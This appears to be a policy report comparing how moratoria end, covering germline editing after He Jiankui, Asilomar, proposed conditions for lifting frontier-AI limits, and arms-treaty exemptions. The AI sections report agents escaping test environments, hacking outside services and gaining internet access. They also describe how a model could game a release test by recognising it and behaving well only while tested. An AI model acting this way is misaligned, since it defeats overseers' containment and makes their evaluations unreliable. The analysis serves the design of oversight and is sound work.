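| No reasonable alternatives | Washing the sperm already prevents the father's HIV from reaching the child | No |
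| Prevents a serious disease | HIV is serious, but the embryos did not have it | Arguable |
| Edits a gene shown to cause or strongly predispose to the disease | Nearly everyone has working copies of CCR5 and most never catch HIV | No |
| Converts the gene to a common version linked to ordinary health | The edits created new mutations with unknown effects | No |
| Credible data on risks and benefits | Unpublished tests on animals and embryos | No |
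| Rigorous oversight during the trial | No independent oversight | No |
| Plans for follow-up over several generations | A plan to monitor the children until they were 18 | In part |
| Maximum transparency | Secret until after the births | No |
| Continued reassessment with public input | None | No |
| Safeguards against other uses | None | No |

His team washed the sperm before fertilisation, so any couple who could get his treatment could have had the same treatment without the editing, and the child would have been just as safe from the father's virus. This answers the best argument he could have made, which is that these couples had no legal alternative because sperm washing is normally part of fertility treatment, and Chinese rules denied such treatment to men with HIV.

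### Who knew beforehand

According to *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?* (Greely, 2019), at least seven American academics had discussed editing human embryos with He Jiankui before the births became public. They were the scientists Matthew Porteus, Stephen Quake, Mark DeWitt, Craig Mello and Michael Deem, and the ethicists William and Ben Hurlbut. Deem, of Rice University, collaborated on the project. All seven said they had discouraged He Jiankui. Several suspected that he was going ahead anyway, and a few knew about the pregnancies months in advance. None told anyone who could have intervened.

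Porteus had served on the committee that wrote the 2017 criteria. He later said he had considered telling someone but did not know where to go. Greely, a law professor at Stanford, where Porteus also worked, thinks the difficulty was real. A scientist who suspects a colleague at the same university can speak to a dean, but would have trouble working out whom to tell at a university in Shenzhen. Scientists also expect to keep each other's unpublished plans confidential, and one who reports a rival may face a lawsuit.

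Greely believes they should have spoken up anyway, and he is largely convinced that scientists should have a duty to report dangerous or unethical research. He suggests creating a body to receive the reports and legally protecting people who make them in good faith. He also expects many reports to come from jealous rivals and disgruntled colleagues, and wonders who would want the job of sorting through them.

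### Did the criteria open the door?

MIT Technology Review argued that both He Jiankui and the experts behind the 2017 report deserved scrutiny. In its view, the experts had implied that edited children were coming by declining to endorse a moratorium and describing when such children would be acceptable. He Jiankui cited the report within a month of its publication, which supports this view. When the news broke, the academies restated the conclusions he had used to justify his work.

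In the National Academy of Medicine's *U.S. NAS and NAM Presidents Issue Statement on the Second International Summit*, the academies' presidents faulted him for not following guidelines such as those in the 2017 report. Of 61 ethics statements that organisations published between 2015 and early 2018, about two-thirds expressly opposed heritable editing for the time being.

The presidents' reading fits the facts better. He Jiankui began before the report existed and hid his work, which suggests he knew that others would try to stop him. He also broke China's prohibition, which contained no criteria to misread. If the official findings are right, the ethics approval was forged, so the report did not persuade an ethics committee either.

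The criteria probably did make the project easier to defend. A scientist facing a doubtful colleague or patient could cite a famous academy's report and shift the discussion to whether he had met its terms. He would have had little to say if he were breaking an unconditional rule. Clearer wording would have removed that defence, but it would not have stopped the project.

### The 2019 call for a moratorium

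In March 2019 Eric Lander, the geneticist who led the Broad Institute, and 17 colleagues from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium on clinical uses of heritable editing. Four of them had helped organise the 2015 summit and two had sat on the 2017 committee. They proposed that governments pledge to allow no such use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, discussed the plan internationally for about two years, published its reasons, and found broad consensus among its own citizens.

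The presidents of the two US academies and the Royal Society replied the same day in the National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (2019). They shared the concerns but did not endorse a moratorium, pointing instead to a new international commission that would define standards for judging proposed trials. They also said society had to reach a broad consensus before anyone made a decision, a condition the organisers of the Hong Kong summit had left out four months earlier when they called for a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards trials.

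Greely thought the argument over the word "moratorium" was partly political theatre. Scientists had repeatedly said that nobody should make edited babies until certain conditions held, and he considered that a moratorium already. He also asked what another one would add when the work was already illegal in most of the countries where it was likely to happen.

His logic is sound, but the procedure Lander and his colleagues proposed would have made a practical difference. The 2015 wording lets a researcher privately conclude that the conditions hold, whereas the 2019 proposal would have required a government to announce its intention and wait, so a secret trial would have been a violation however good its science. But governments would have joined voluntarily and could have left without penalty. Greely seemed to doubt that an enforceable treaty was achievable, and wished "good luck" to anyone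 who wanted one.

### The 2020 pathway

The commission's report, *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (National Academies and the Royal Society, September 2020), advised against any pregnancy from an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones. It also recommended that each country hold an extensive public debate before deciding whether to permit the technology. It would limit the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples with little or no chance of having a healthy, genetically related child. It also called for an international panel to regularly assess whether the science was good enough, and for a way for scientists to report colleagues who broke the rules.

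The pathway addressed several of the failures in the He Jiankui case, but critics objected to having a pathway at all. In the Center for Genetics and Society's *Setting Aside Social Concerns and Public Participation, Scientific Committee Maps a Pathway*, Darnovsky called the commission's mandate "flawed from the start". The academies had asked for a route to clinical use that could be followed if society accepted it, but society had not yet decided. The commission would reply that a country cannot sensibly debate a technology without knowing what safe use would require.

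For now, the safety condition works much like a ban. CRISPR often edits only some of an embryo's cells, and a clinic can remove only a few cells for testing without harming the embryo. If a fifth of the cells contain a faulty edit and the clinic tests five at random, the chance that all five look healthy is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The commission found it "difficult to envision" a test that would establish, before implantation, that every cell was correct.

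Few US couples would qualify. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 diseases which found that fewer than a dozen US births a year could benefit, because nearly all other couples can have a healthy child by testing their embryos. But the commission estimated that up to 200 couples in India would be certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and that there could be thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa who would be certain to pass on sickle cell disease.

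### New laws and a longer moratorium

In March 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. A prosecutor would no longer need to charge someone like He Jiankui with practising medicine illegally. In 2024 China's science ministry issued guidelines that again ruled out clinical use. Oversight of non-heritable editing still fails at times. In November 2026 Chinese state media reported that a six-year-old girl had died in a gene-editing trial for a condition that did not threaten her life (CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026)). The scientist lost his job after her death.

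At the third international summit, in 2023, the organisers again concluded that nobody had shown heritable editing to be safe and that the public debate was unfinished. In May 2025 three gene-therapy organisations went further and called for a ten-year international moratorium. They were two scientific societies, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine. They estimated that the research needed to understand the risks would take "much more than a decade". Their members develop non-heritable treatments and would suffer if another scandal turned the public against all gene editing. That gives them an interest in the moratorium, though it does not make their estimate wrong.

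### Companies working towards edited babies

Several start-ups announced plans for embryo editing in 2025. The best funded, Preventive in San Francisco, has raised about $30 million from investors including Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Preventive says it wants to find out whether new editing tools can safely correct "devastating genetic conditions". *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive's executives had privately spoken of a couple interested in taking part. According to KQED, co-founder Lucas Harrington called this inaccurate and said the company would not bring a baby to term until it had done enough preclinical research. The company has also considered working in the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal (The Independent).

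Cathy Tie, a former partner of He Jiankui, co-founded a competitor, Manhattan Genomics, which closed after a dispute between its founders. In March 2026 she launched Origin Genomics. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that the company aims to show that the benefits of editing out disease outweigh the risks. Origin promises to work legally, only in the United States, and under independent ethics oversight. But Tie has also suggested using state "Right to Try" laws to get around the federal restrictions (*Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, Biopolitical Times). Legislators wrote those laws mainly to give seriously ill patients access to unapproved treatments, so it is doubtful that they cover embryos.

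Others are openly interested in enhancement. Bootstrap Bio, another start-up, asks on its website why "only the smart" should have access to smart genes. Max Berry, a biologist who co-founded the company Nucleostream, told a 2025 conference in Berkeley that there was little benefit in using embryo editing against disease because so few couples need it. He suggested implanting edited embryos abroad and thought a well-funded group could do it within 12 to 24 months.

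Berry's point about demand is a problem for the companies that promise to treat only disease, because a dozen births a year would not repay $30 million. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, would start with the few couples who have no alternative, but thinks it would be reasonable to expand later to couples who produce some healthy embryos. The criteria of 2017 and 2020 restrict editing to too few patients to support a business, so any company that follows them will have a reason to ask for looser criteria.

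In June 2026, a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, at two sites in single-celled human embryos. The team did not implant the embryos. Nucleus Genomics, an embryo-screening company, supported the research. Alexis Komor, a pioneer of base editing, said Egli's team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" (Tangermann (2026), *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). No such agreement appears in the 2015 statement, which supported laboratory research on embryos. Scientists who relied on an unwritten norm had assumed that others understood it as they did.

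### Who could have refused

Before the twins were born, nobody who knew about the project had the power to stop it. The academies could only advise. The hospital's ethics committee and the health ministry could have refused permission, but He Jiankui kept the truth from them. The scientists who did know could only try to talk him out of it.

The norms still had some influence. He Jiankui's disgrace and imprisonment have presumably discouraged imitators. But the threat of punishment deters only people who expect to end up worse off, and He expected acclaim. Punishing him also could not undo the changes to three children's DNA.

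Researchers have held back more reliably where someone could refuse permission. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos but would ask the authorities first. Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and he did not go ahead. In the United States, the FDA cannot authorise a trial while the rider is in force. The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and a related method, told Undark that its written licences prohibit heritable editing in humans. The institute can enforce a licence in court, unlike the 2015 statement, but non-profit laboratories do not need one for internal research.

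According to Fortune (2025), 70 countries outlaw embryo editing or block it through funding rules, but many others do neither. Preventive's promise to wait for enough evidence is the same kind of condition as those set in 2015 and 2017. If the company moved to a country with no regulator for embryo editing, its own executives would decide when there was enough evidence.

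## How a pause ends: Asilomar and the conditions proposed for AI

In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain gene-splicing experiments, and proposed a conference early the next year to discuss what should follow. Researchers complied. The conference took place at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and safety rules replaced the moratorium. Proposals for an AI pause rarely include such a definite plan for ending it. Several name a condition, such as a scientific consensus that AI is safe, but don't specify who would decide whether it has been met.

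### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources. By 1973 they could insert it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He put off the experiment after colleagues objected, and later led the committee that wrote the 1974 letter.

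The committee asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could copy itself in a cell. The committee asked only for caution in splicing other animal DNA into bacteria, which left much of the field free to continue. The deferral would last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading.

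Nobody had measured the hazards by February 1975, but the roughly 150 people at Asilomar, most of them scientists, agreed on a way to contain them. The riskier an experiment seemed, the stricter its precautions would be. These included physical barriers and bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Some experiments had to wait until someone had bred such bacteria, and the participants still ruled out a few, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. In June 1976 NIH issued detailed guidelines with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment.

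No one is known to have broken the 1974 moratorium. Few laboratories could yet do the work, and some of the leading ones belonged to members of Berg's committee, who were giving up their own experiments. Most researchers depended on public grants, and many feared that Congress would impose harsher restrictions if they did not restrain themselves. The halt was also short and put no company out of business, whereas a frontier AI company would have to suspend the work its future revenue depends on.

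NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions. New evidence supported these changes. Government researchers had put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. Berg's committee had asked scientists to defer this kind of experiment, so researchers could get the evidence only after the moratorium ended, by doing the experiment in a high-containment laboratory. NIH also loosened the rules openly, by revising the text, although many scientists who argued for the changes stood to benefit from them.

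Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. Asilomar's organisers had chosen the participants and left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. The following year, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents to review them. After months of hearings, the board reached much the same conclusion as the scientists, recommending that the work be allowed under NIH's rules with some extra precautions. This public consultation took about as long as the original moratorium had lasted.

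### What earlier treaties offer

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how an international limit on training compute should end. A *relaxation condition* loosens a restriction when the condition is met, for example by raising the limit, and a *termination condition* ends the agreement for good. Finke looked for precedents in arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change. None of them defines an achievement that would end the whole treaty.

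The arms control treaties mostly set rules for how a state may leave before their purpose is achieved. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty had a term of 15 years and let either side withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many members do not recognise its withdrawal. An AI agreement that lasted until AI was safe would therefore need a kind of clause that these treaties lack.

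Finke proposes four criteria for a good condition, in order of importance:

1. **Accuracy:** the condition holds only when the parties have dealt with the risks.
2. **Preservation of sovereignty:** a government that changes its mind about AI has a plausible way out.
3. **Verifiability:** everyone can tell whether the condition holds.
4. **Precedent:** similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

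| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
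| Conditions written later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects, such as cyberattacks and unemployment. None of the proposed conditions is both highly accurate and easy to verify. Anyone can check whether a fixed end date has passed, but the date doesn't reflect the level of risk. Progress in safety research matters a great deal but is hard to measure.

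### People will work to meet the condition

The most important warning in Finke's study is that companies with money at stake will work hard to satisfy a condition for relaxing restrictions, whatever its purpose. Someone who wants the restrictions to stay could work just as hard to keep the condition from being met, even after AI had become safe. The condition has to remain accurate while both groups try to manipulate it. He Jiankui's use of the 2017 germline criteria shows that a published list may do little to restrain someone who has already decided to go ahead.

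A condition that requires a period without AI incidents is easy for both sides to manipulate. Finke points out that an opponent of relaxation could cause incidents on purpose. A company that wanted the pause to end could also choose not to report its own. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in a Beijing business newspaper, reports that two companies affected by escaped Anthropic models noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. If victims cannot detect an incident, the official count depends on reports from developers who want it to be zero. Even an accurate count of zero would cover only the models the agreement allowed, and the models it held back might behave differently.

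### Finke's recommendation

Finke proposes that the agreement run for five years, during which a new organisation would draft conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change, and the parties would need to agree on them. If they could not, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. After an extraordinary event, such as a country outside the agreement catching up, any party could withdraw on four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

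The model for this plan is the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members committed to studying the ozone layer before they knew what to restrict. They agreed on binding limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI moves faster, Finke would impose the restrictions at once and postpone only the decision about how to lift them. This seems sensible, since the drafters would learn from five years of restricted development which safety methods work.

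One of the plan's two weak points is that it favours whoever wants the agreement to end. A government with that aim need only reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. The whaling moratorium instead favours continuation, because its zero catch limits stay in place unless three-quarters of the votes favour a change.

The other weak point is the five-year wait, because a fixed compute limit allows more capable models as training methods improve. If training efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 3⁵ = 243 in five years. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. Unless the parties kept lowering the limit or also restricted research, most of the relaxation would happen before the organisation proposed any conditions for it.

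### Who could declare the conditions met?

Finke quotes three conditions that Scher and colleagues propose for lifting the restrictions in their treaty: an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution. Scher and colleagues expect this could take decades.

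The 2025 superintelligence statement also requires scientific consensus and public support. Under either proposal, someone would have to decide who qualifies as a scientist and count how many agree. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. If that figure fell to 5%, an optimist could call the result a consensus, while a pessimist could reply that no engineer would board an aircraft that 5% of engineers gave at least a 10% chance of crashing. The result could also depend on whether the survey included company employees, who know the newest models best but often own shares in their employer.

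The treaty covers who decides more carefully. Because the United States and China would each have a veto on its Executive Council, neither could easily declare a consensus alone. But if both governments wanted the economic benefits of stronger AI, they could agree to loosen the limits while most scientists still objected. A global AI project would be easier to recognise than a consensus, since it either exists or doesn't. However, Finke notes that if the condition required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the restrictions in force by staying out.

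Public support could be measured by opinion polls, referendums or votes in legislatures. These could produce different results in the same country, and Finke found little polling on limits to AI outside a few countries such as the United States and Britain. It is also unclear whether support in some countries could outweigh opposition in others that would bear the same risks. Companies could satisfy the condition by spending heavily on advertising, without making AI any safer. The statement's signers guard against this by also requiring scientific consensus.

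### OpenAI's pauses of its own training

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and later restarted them one by one. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release.

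When OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra, an unreleased model. Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new, more secure systems first. Different kinds of work were therefore paused for different lengths of time, and the company decided when each pause ended.

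OpenAI made substantial changes in the meantime. It isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. Staff are expected to stop the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the monitored activity, a considerable amount for a company to commit voluntarily.

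The next pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error on 20 September to gain limited internet access. 北京商报 reports that the model contacted a public chatbot and that OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, while ChatGPT kept running. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

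Training resumed on 1 October without internet access. Before that, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from the new environments and fixed the flaws they found. It announced the restart on 23 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

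OpenAI itself decided to resume. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Nobody outside the company had to agree, and outsiders cannot check whether a condition like "when we are confident" has been met. The scientists at Asilomar also judged their own work, but they did so in front of reporters and left written rules that NIH could apply to everyone it funded.

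OpenAI has since moved towards conditions that an outsider could check. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. A full safety case, a comprehensive evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation, remains an aspiration. By November, OpenAI required models to pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before public release (EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026)). These requirements would come close to a real relaxation condition if OpenAI let an independent body see the documents and refuse permission.

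### Turning "solved well enough" into a condition

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, and the parties agree to raise the limit to 10²⁵ once alignment is "solved well enough". That phrase is too vague to verify, so the drafters replace it with a test. They borrow the format of an experiment that Finke describes, in which paid testers tried to make an AI system produce harmful output in ten test cases. The new condition reads:

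*A model above a set capability score undergoes 3,000 hours of testing by paid outsiders and takes none of ten forbidden actions, such as copying itself to another computer.*

Anyone can now tell whether a company has met the condition, but a company could meet it without having solved alignment. It could train its model to avoid the ten actions but not an eleventh. It could also keep submitting models until one passed by luck. If each model independently has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 22 passes is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. A capable model might also recognise that it was being tested and behave well only during the test.

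Even a test passed honestly can miss rare failures. If a model takes a forbidden action at random, on average once every 1,000 hours, it has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 hours of testing without one. At a million hours of use a day, the same model would take about a thousand forbidden actions daily. In the experiment that Finke describes, no tester defeated the system in all ten cases during roughly 3,000 hours of work. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

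The drafters can fix some of these problems. Independent testers could choose the forbidden actions in secret after the company submits its model, and the rules could require a company that fails to wait six months before trying again. A public challenge could follow the paid testing. The limit could rise threefold instead of tenfold, with another test before the next increase, and it could return to its old level if serious problems appeared.

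These repairs do not help with a model that recognises tests. They also cannot show how a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP will behave, because the company has tested only smaller ones. The biologists who studied the mouse virus dealt with a similar problem by doing the risky experiment in a sealed laboratory. An AI regulator could likewise permit one larger model under strict containment and study it before raising the limit for everyone. But OpenAI's model gained internet access in September after the company had spent weeks strengthening its barriers, so the containment would also need demanding tests. People would still have to judge whether the results applied to other models, since no score can determine that.

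### A date, a council or a vote

A fixed date avoids argument about whether someone has met the condition, but it arrives whether or not the risk has fallen. Finke expects developers who were confident the agreement would lapse to spend the time preparing for its end. They could accumulate chips, data and untested methods, then begin their largest runs on the first legal day. A date also gives lobbyists a deadline to organise around. If the date is only a target, it may slip, as it did when the US pause on gain-of-function research, meant to last less than a year, lasted more than three.

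An expert council can consider evidence that no formula anticipated, including signs that a company has gamed a test, but governments may not accept its answer. Finke observes that a government might worry more than the council about unemployment and less about rogue AI, or might tolerate more risk. Many of the best-qualified experts work for the companies under restriction, and others have spent years campaigning for a pause. The council could also deadlock, as the whaling commission's Scientific Committee often did. Asking the council narrower questions would help, such as whether a particular method of detecting deception works on the largest permitted models.

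A vote among governments gives the decision political authority, but governments vote according to their interests as well as the evidence. A country behind in AI could vote to keep the limits until it caught up, and one ahead could vote to lift them while its advantage lasted. The voting threshold largely determines which mistake is more likely. A simple majority may end a pause too soon, while a single veto can keep it going long after the danger has passed.

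A treaty could combine the three so that each makes up for another's weakness. Restrictions would be relaxed only if the council found that the risks were low enough and governments then voted for it, and both would have to consider the question by a fixed date. If they failed to agree, the restrictions would continue for two more years until the next vote, rather than lapse as they could under Finke's plan. Governments would be more reluctant to join an agreement that was so hard to end. A right to withdraw would reassure them, but if the United States or China used it, the other would probably follow.

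## Research exemptions in chemical, nuclear and biological arms treaties

Scientists who develop gas masks or antidotes need small amounts of the poisons they protect against. The drafters of arms treaties therefore had to permit some research without enabling weapons development, and they tried three approaches. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows research within fixed quantity limits and under inspection. The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention allows any research that a peaceful purpose justifies, without inspections.

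### A tonne of nerve agent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its 193 members to make, keep or use chemical weapons. Many industrial chemicals are poisonous, so the convention defines a weapon partly by purpose. A toxic chemical is not a weapon if its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine, law enforcement or protection against toxic chemicals, and the type and quantity fit that purpose.

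For the chemicals in Schedule 1, a list that includes sarin and mustard gas, the drafters added numbers. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the rules. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, and may acquire no more than one tonne in any year. It may make them only at certain places:

| Place | Limit | Permitted purposes | Declared and inspected? |
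|---|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" | The national tonne | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | Yes |
| One further facility | 10 kg a year | Protective | Yes |
| Other facilities | 10 kg a year each | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Yes |
| Laboratories | Less than 100 g a year each | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | No |

A government approves its own facilities, much as Japan approved its own whalers, but it cannot raise the limits. It must send the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) a technical description of any new facility 180 days before work starts. Each year it forecasts what the declared facilities will make, and later reports what they made. Inspectors visit and install monitoring instruments. They check the total at the small-scale facility, and at the others they also check that the quantities are "consistent with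 needs for the declared purpose". The International Court of Justice asked a similar question about Japan's 850 minke whales, but the inspectors can ask theirs while the work is going on.

The annex also limits equipment. No reaction vessel at the small-scale facility may hold more than 100 litres, and the production lines may not run continuously. A government that wanted to make far more than a tonne would first have to build something an inspector could see.

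The rules are stricter for work that is closer to weapons. A university may make up to 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for medical research without an international declaration, but protective research, which involves studying how an agent would perform in an attack, must take place at a declared facility. Governments normally give 30 days' notice before sending a Schedule 1 chemical abroad. This proved too strict for saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, so members now let governments send up to 5 milligrams for medical or diagnostic use and give notice at the time.

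### How governments have cheated

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. If all 193 members held the full tonne that each is allowed for research, the total would be less than 0.3% of that amount. No government is publicly known to have built an arsenal through its declared research facilities.

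Governments have also violated arms treaties without using the research exemptions. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it did not declare everything. Inspectors found traces of undeclared agents, some of them at the research centre that had run the weapons programme. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine in 2017.

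Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. The following March, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denies involvement. The poison fitted in a perfume bottle. A one-tonne limit can keep a country from equipping an army, but it does little to prevent murder, because a lethal dose is far smaller than the 100 grams a laboratory may make without declaring it.

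Novichoks were not on Schedule 1 at the time. Using one as a weapon was illegal, but the declaration rules for listed chemicals did not apply to making one. In 2019 the members added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical, the first change to the lists since the convention took effect, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022).

The Chemical Weapons Convention's exemption for law enforcement has no quantity limit, and members have argued about it far more. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hundreds of people hostage. The gas killed more than 100 hostages. Russia treated this as law enforcement. Members did not decide until 2021, and then by a divided vote, that spraying drugs that act on the brain is not legitimate law enforcement.

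### Why nobody can see a peaceful purpose

In the 1950s and 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions for mining and large construction projects. Countries without nuclear weapons worried about missing out on the technology and, according to *More on nuclear treaties* (Gilinsky, 2024), insisted that the Non-Proliferation Treaty guarantee them access. Article V promised them the benefits of peaceful explosions, under international observation and at a charge "as low as possible". The nuclear powers would supply the devices, since the treaty forbade other members from building nuclear explosives for any purpose. The nuclear powers never carried out an explosion for another country under Article V.

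India objected to that prohibition and stayed out of the treaty. Canada had supplied it with a reactor, and the United States had supplied the heavy water to run the reactor, which India had promised to use for peaceful purposes. According to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), the reactor came with lax safeguards, and India made plutonium from its spent fuel. India held that explosives could be peaceful. The United States considered that position "tantamount" to developing a weapons capability, and in 1970 it sent India a diplomatic note about the terms of the heavy water supply.

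On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device underground at Pokhran, with a force the Nuclear Museum puts at 8,000 tons of TNT. Officials called it a peaceful explosion and said, correctly, that India had broken no treaty. But Raja Ramanna, one of the scientists in charge, later admitted that "the Pokhran test was a bomb". Canada soon withdrew its support for India's nuclear programme.

Measuring a nuclear explosion could not have shown whether its purpose was peaceful or military. Seismometers record the energy that reaches the surrounding rock, and leaking gases carry traces of the nuclear fuel. Both depend on the device and the ground, whatever the engineers intended. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* states that there is "no essential distinction" between the technology of peaceful nuclear explosives and that of nuclear weapons.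 Even an engineer who only wants to dig a canal learns whether the design works and how powerful it is, which is what a weapons test is for.

### The 1976 treaty's way round the problem

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons (the force of 150,000 tons of TNT). Either country could have evaded the limit by calling a larger test peaceful, so in 1976 they signed a second treaty that set the same limit for each peaceful explosion.

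They also stopped trying to judge each explosion's purpose and classified it by location instead. Any explosion outside the weapons test sites counted as peaceful, and any test to develop a nuclear device had to take place at a test site. A country could set off several charges together, up to 1,500 kilotons in total, but could exceed 150 kilotons only if the other side could measure each charge separately. For the larger explosions, visiting inspectors could place instruments near the charge and calculate its yield from the speed of the shock front through the rock. The host country had to tell them the detonation time two days ahead, to within a tenth of a second.

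Of these exemptions, the one for peaceful nuclear explosions has the most careful inspection rules, but nobody used them on an explosion after they took effect in December 1990. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had abandoned peaceful explosions, which had brought few economic benefits and raised environmental concerns. The rules also depended on weapons tests of up to 150 kilotons being legal, because under a complete test ban even a small peaceful explosion would yield military knowledge that the ban was meant to keep countries from gaining.

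### How the test-ban negotiators reached zero

When negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests began in 1994, each nuclear power wanted to keep some kind of explosion legal. France and Britain asked for occasional tests of weapon safety. The Acronym Institute lists the thresholds below which governments reportedly wanted to permit explosions, measured in TNT: 1.8 kilograms for the United States, 40 to 50 kilograms for Britain, 10 tons for Russia and 100 to 300 tons for France. China officially opposed any threshold but reportedly wanted it set in the hundreds of tons if the treaty had to include one. The other powers distrusted even the American figure because they thought US scientists could learn a lot about weapon design from such a small explosion.

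In August 1995 the United States decided to support a ban on nuclear test explosions of any yield, and France and Britain soon accepted this. The zero limit ended the bargaining over how large a permitted test could be, but it suited the countries that already had data from hundreds of tests.

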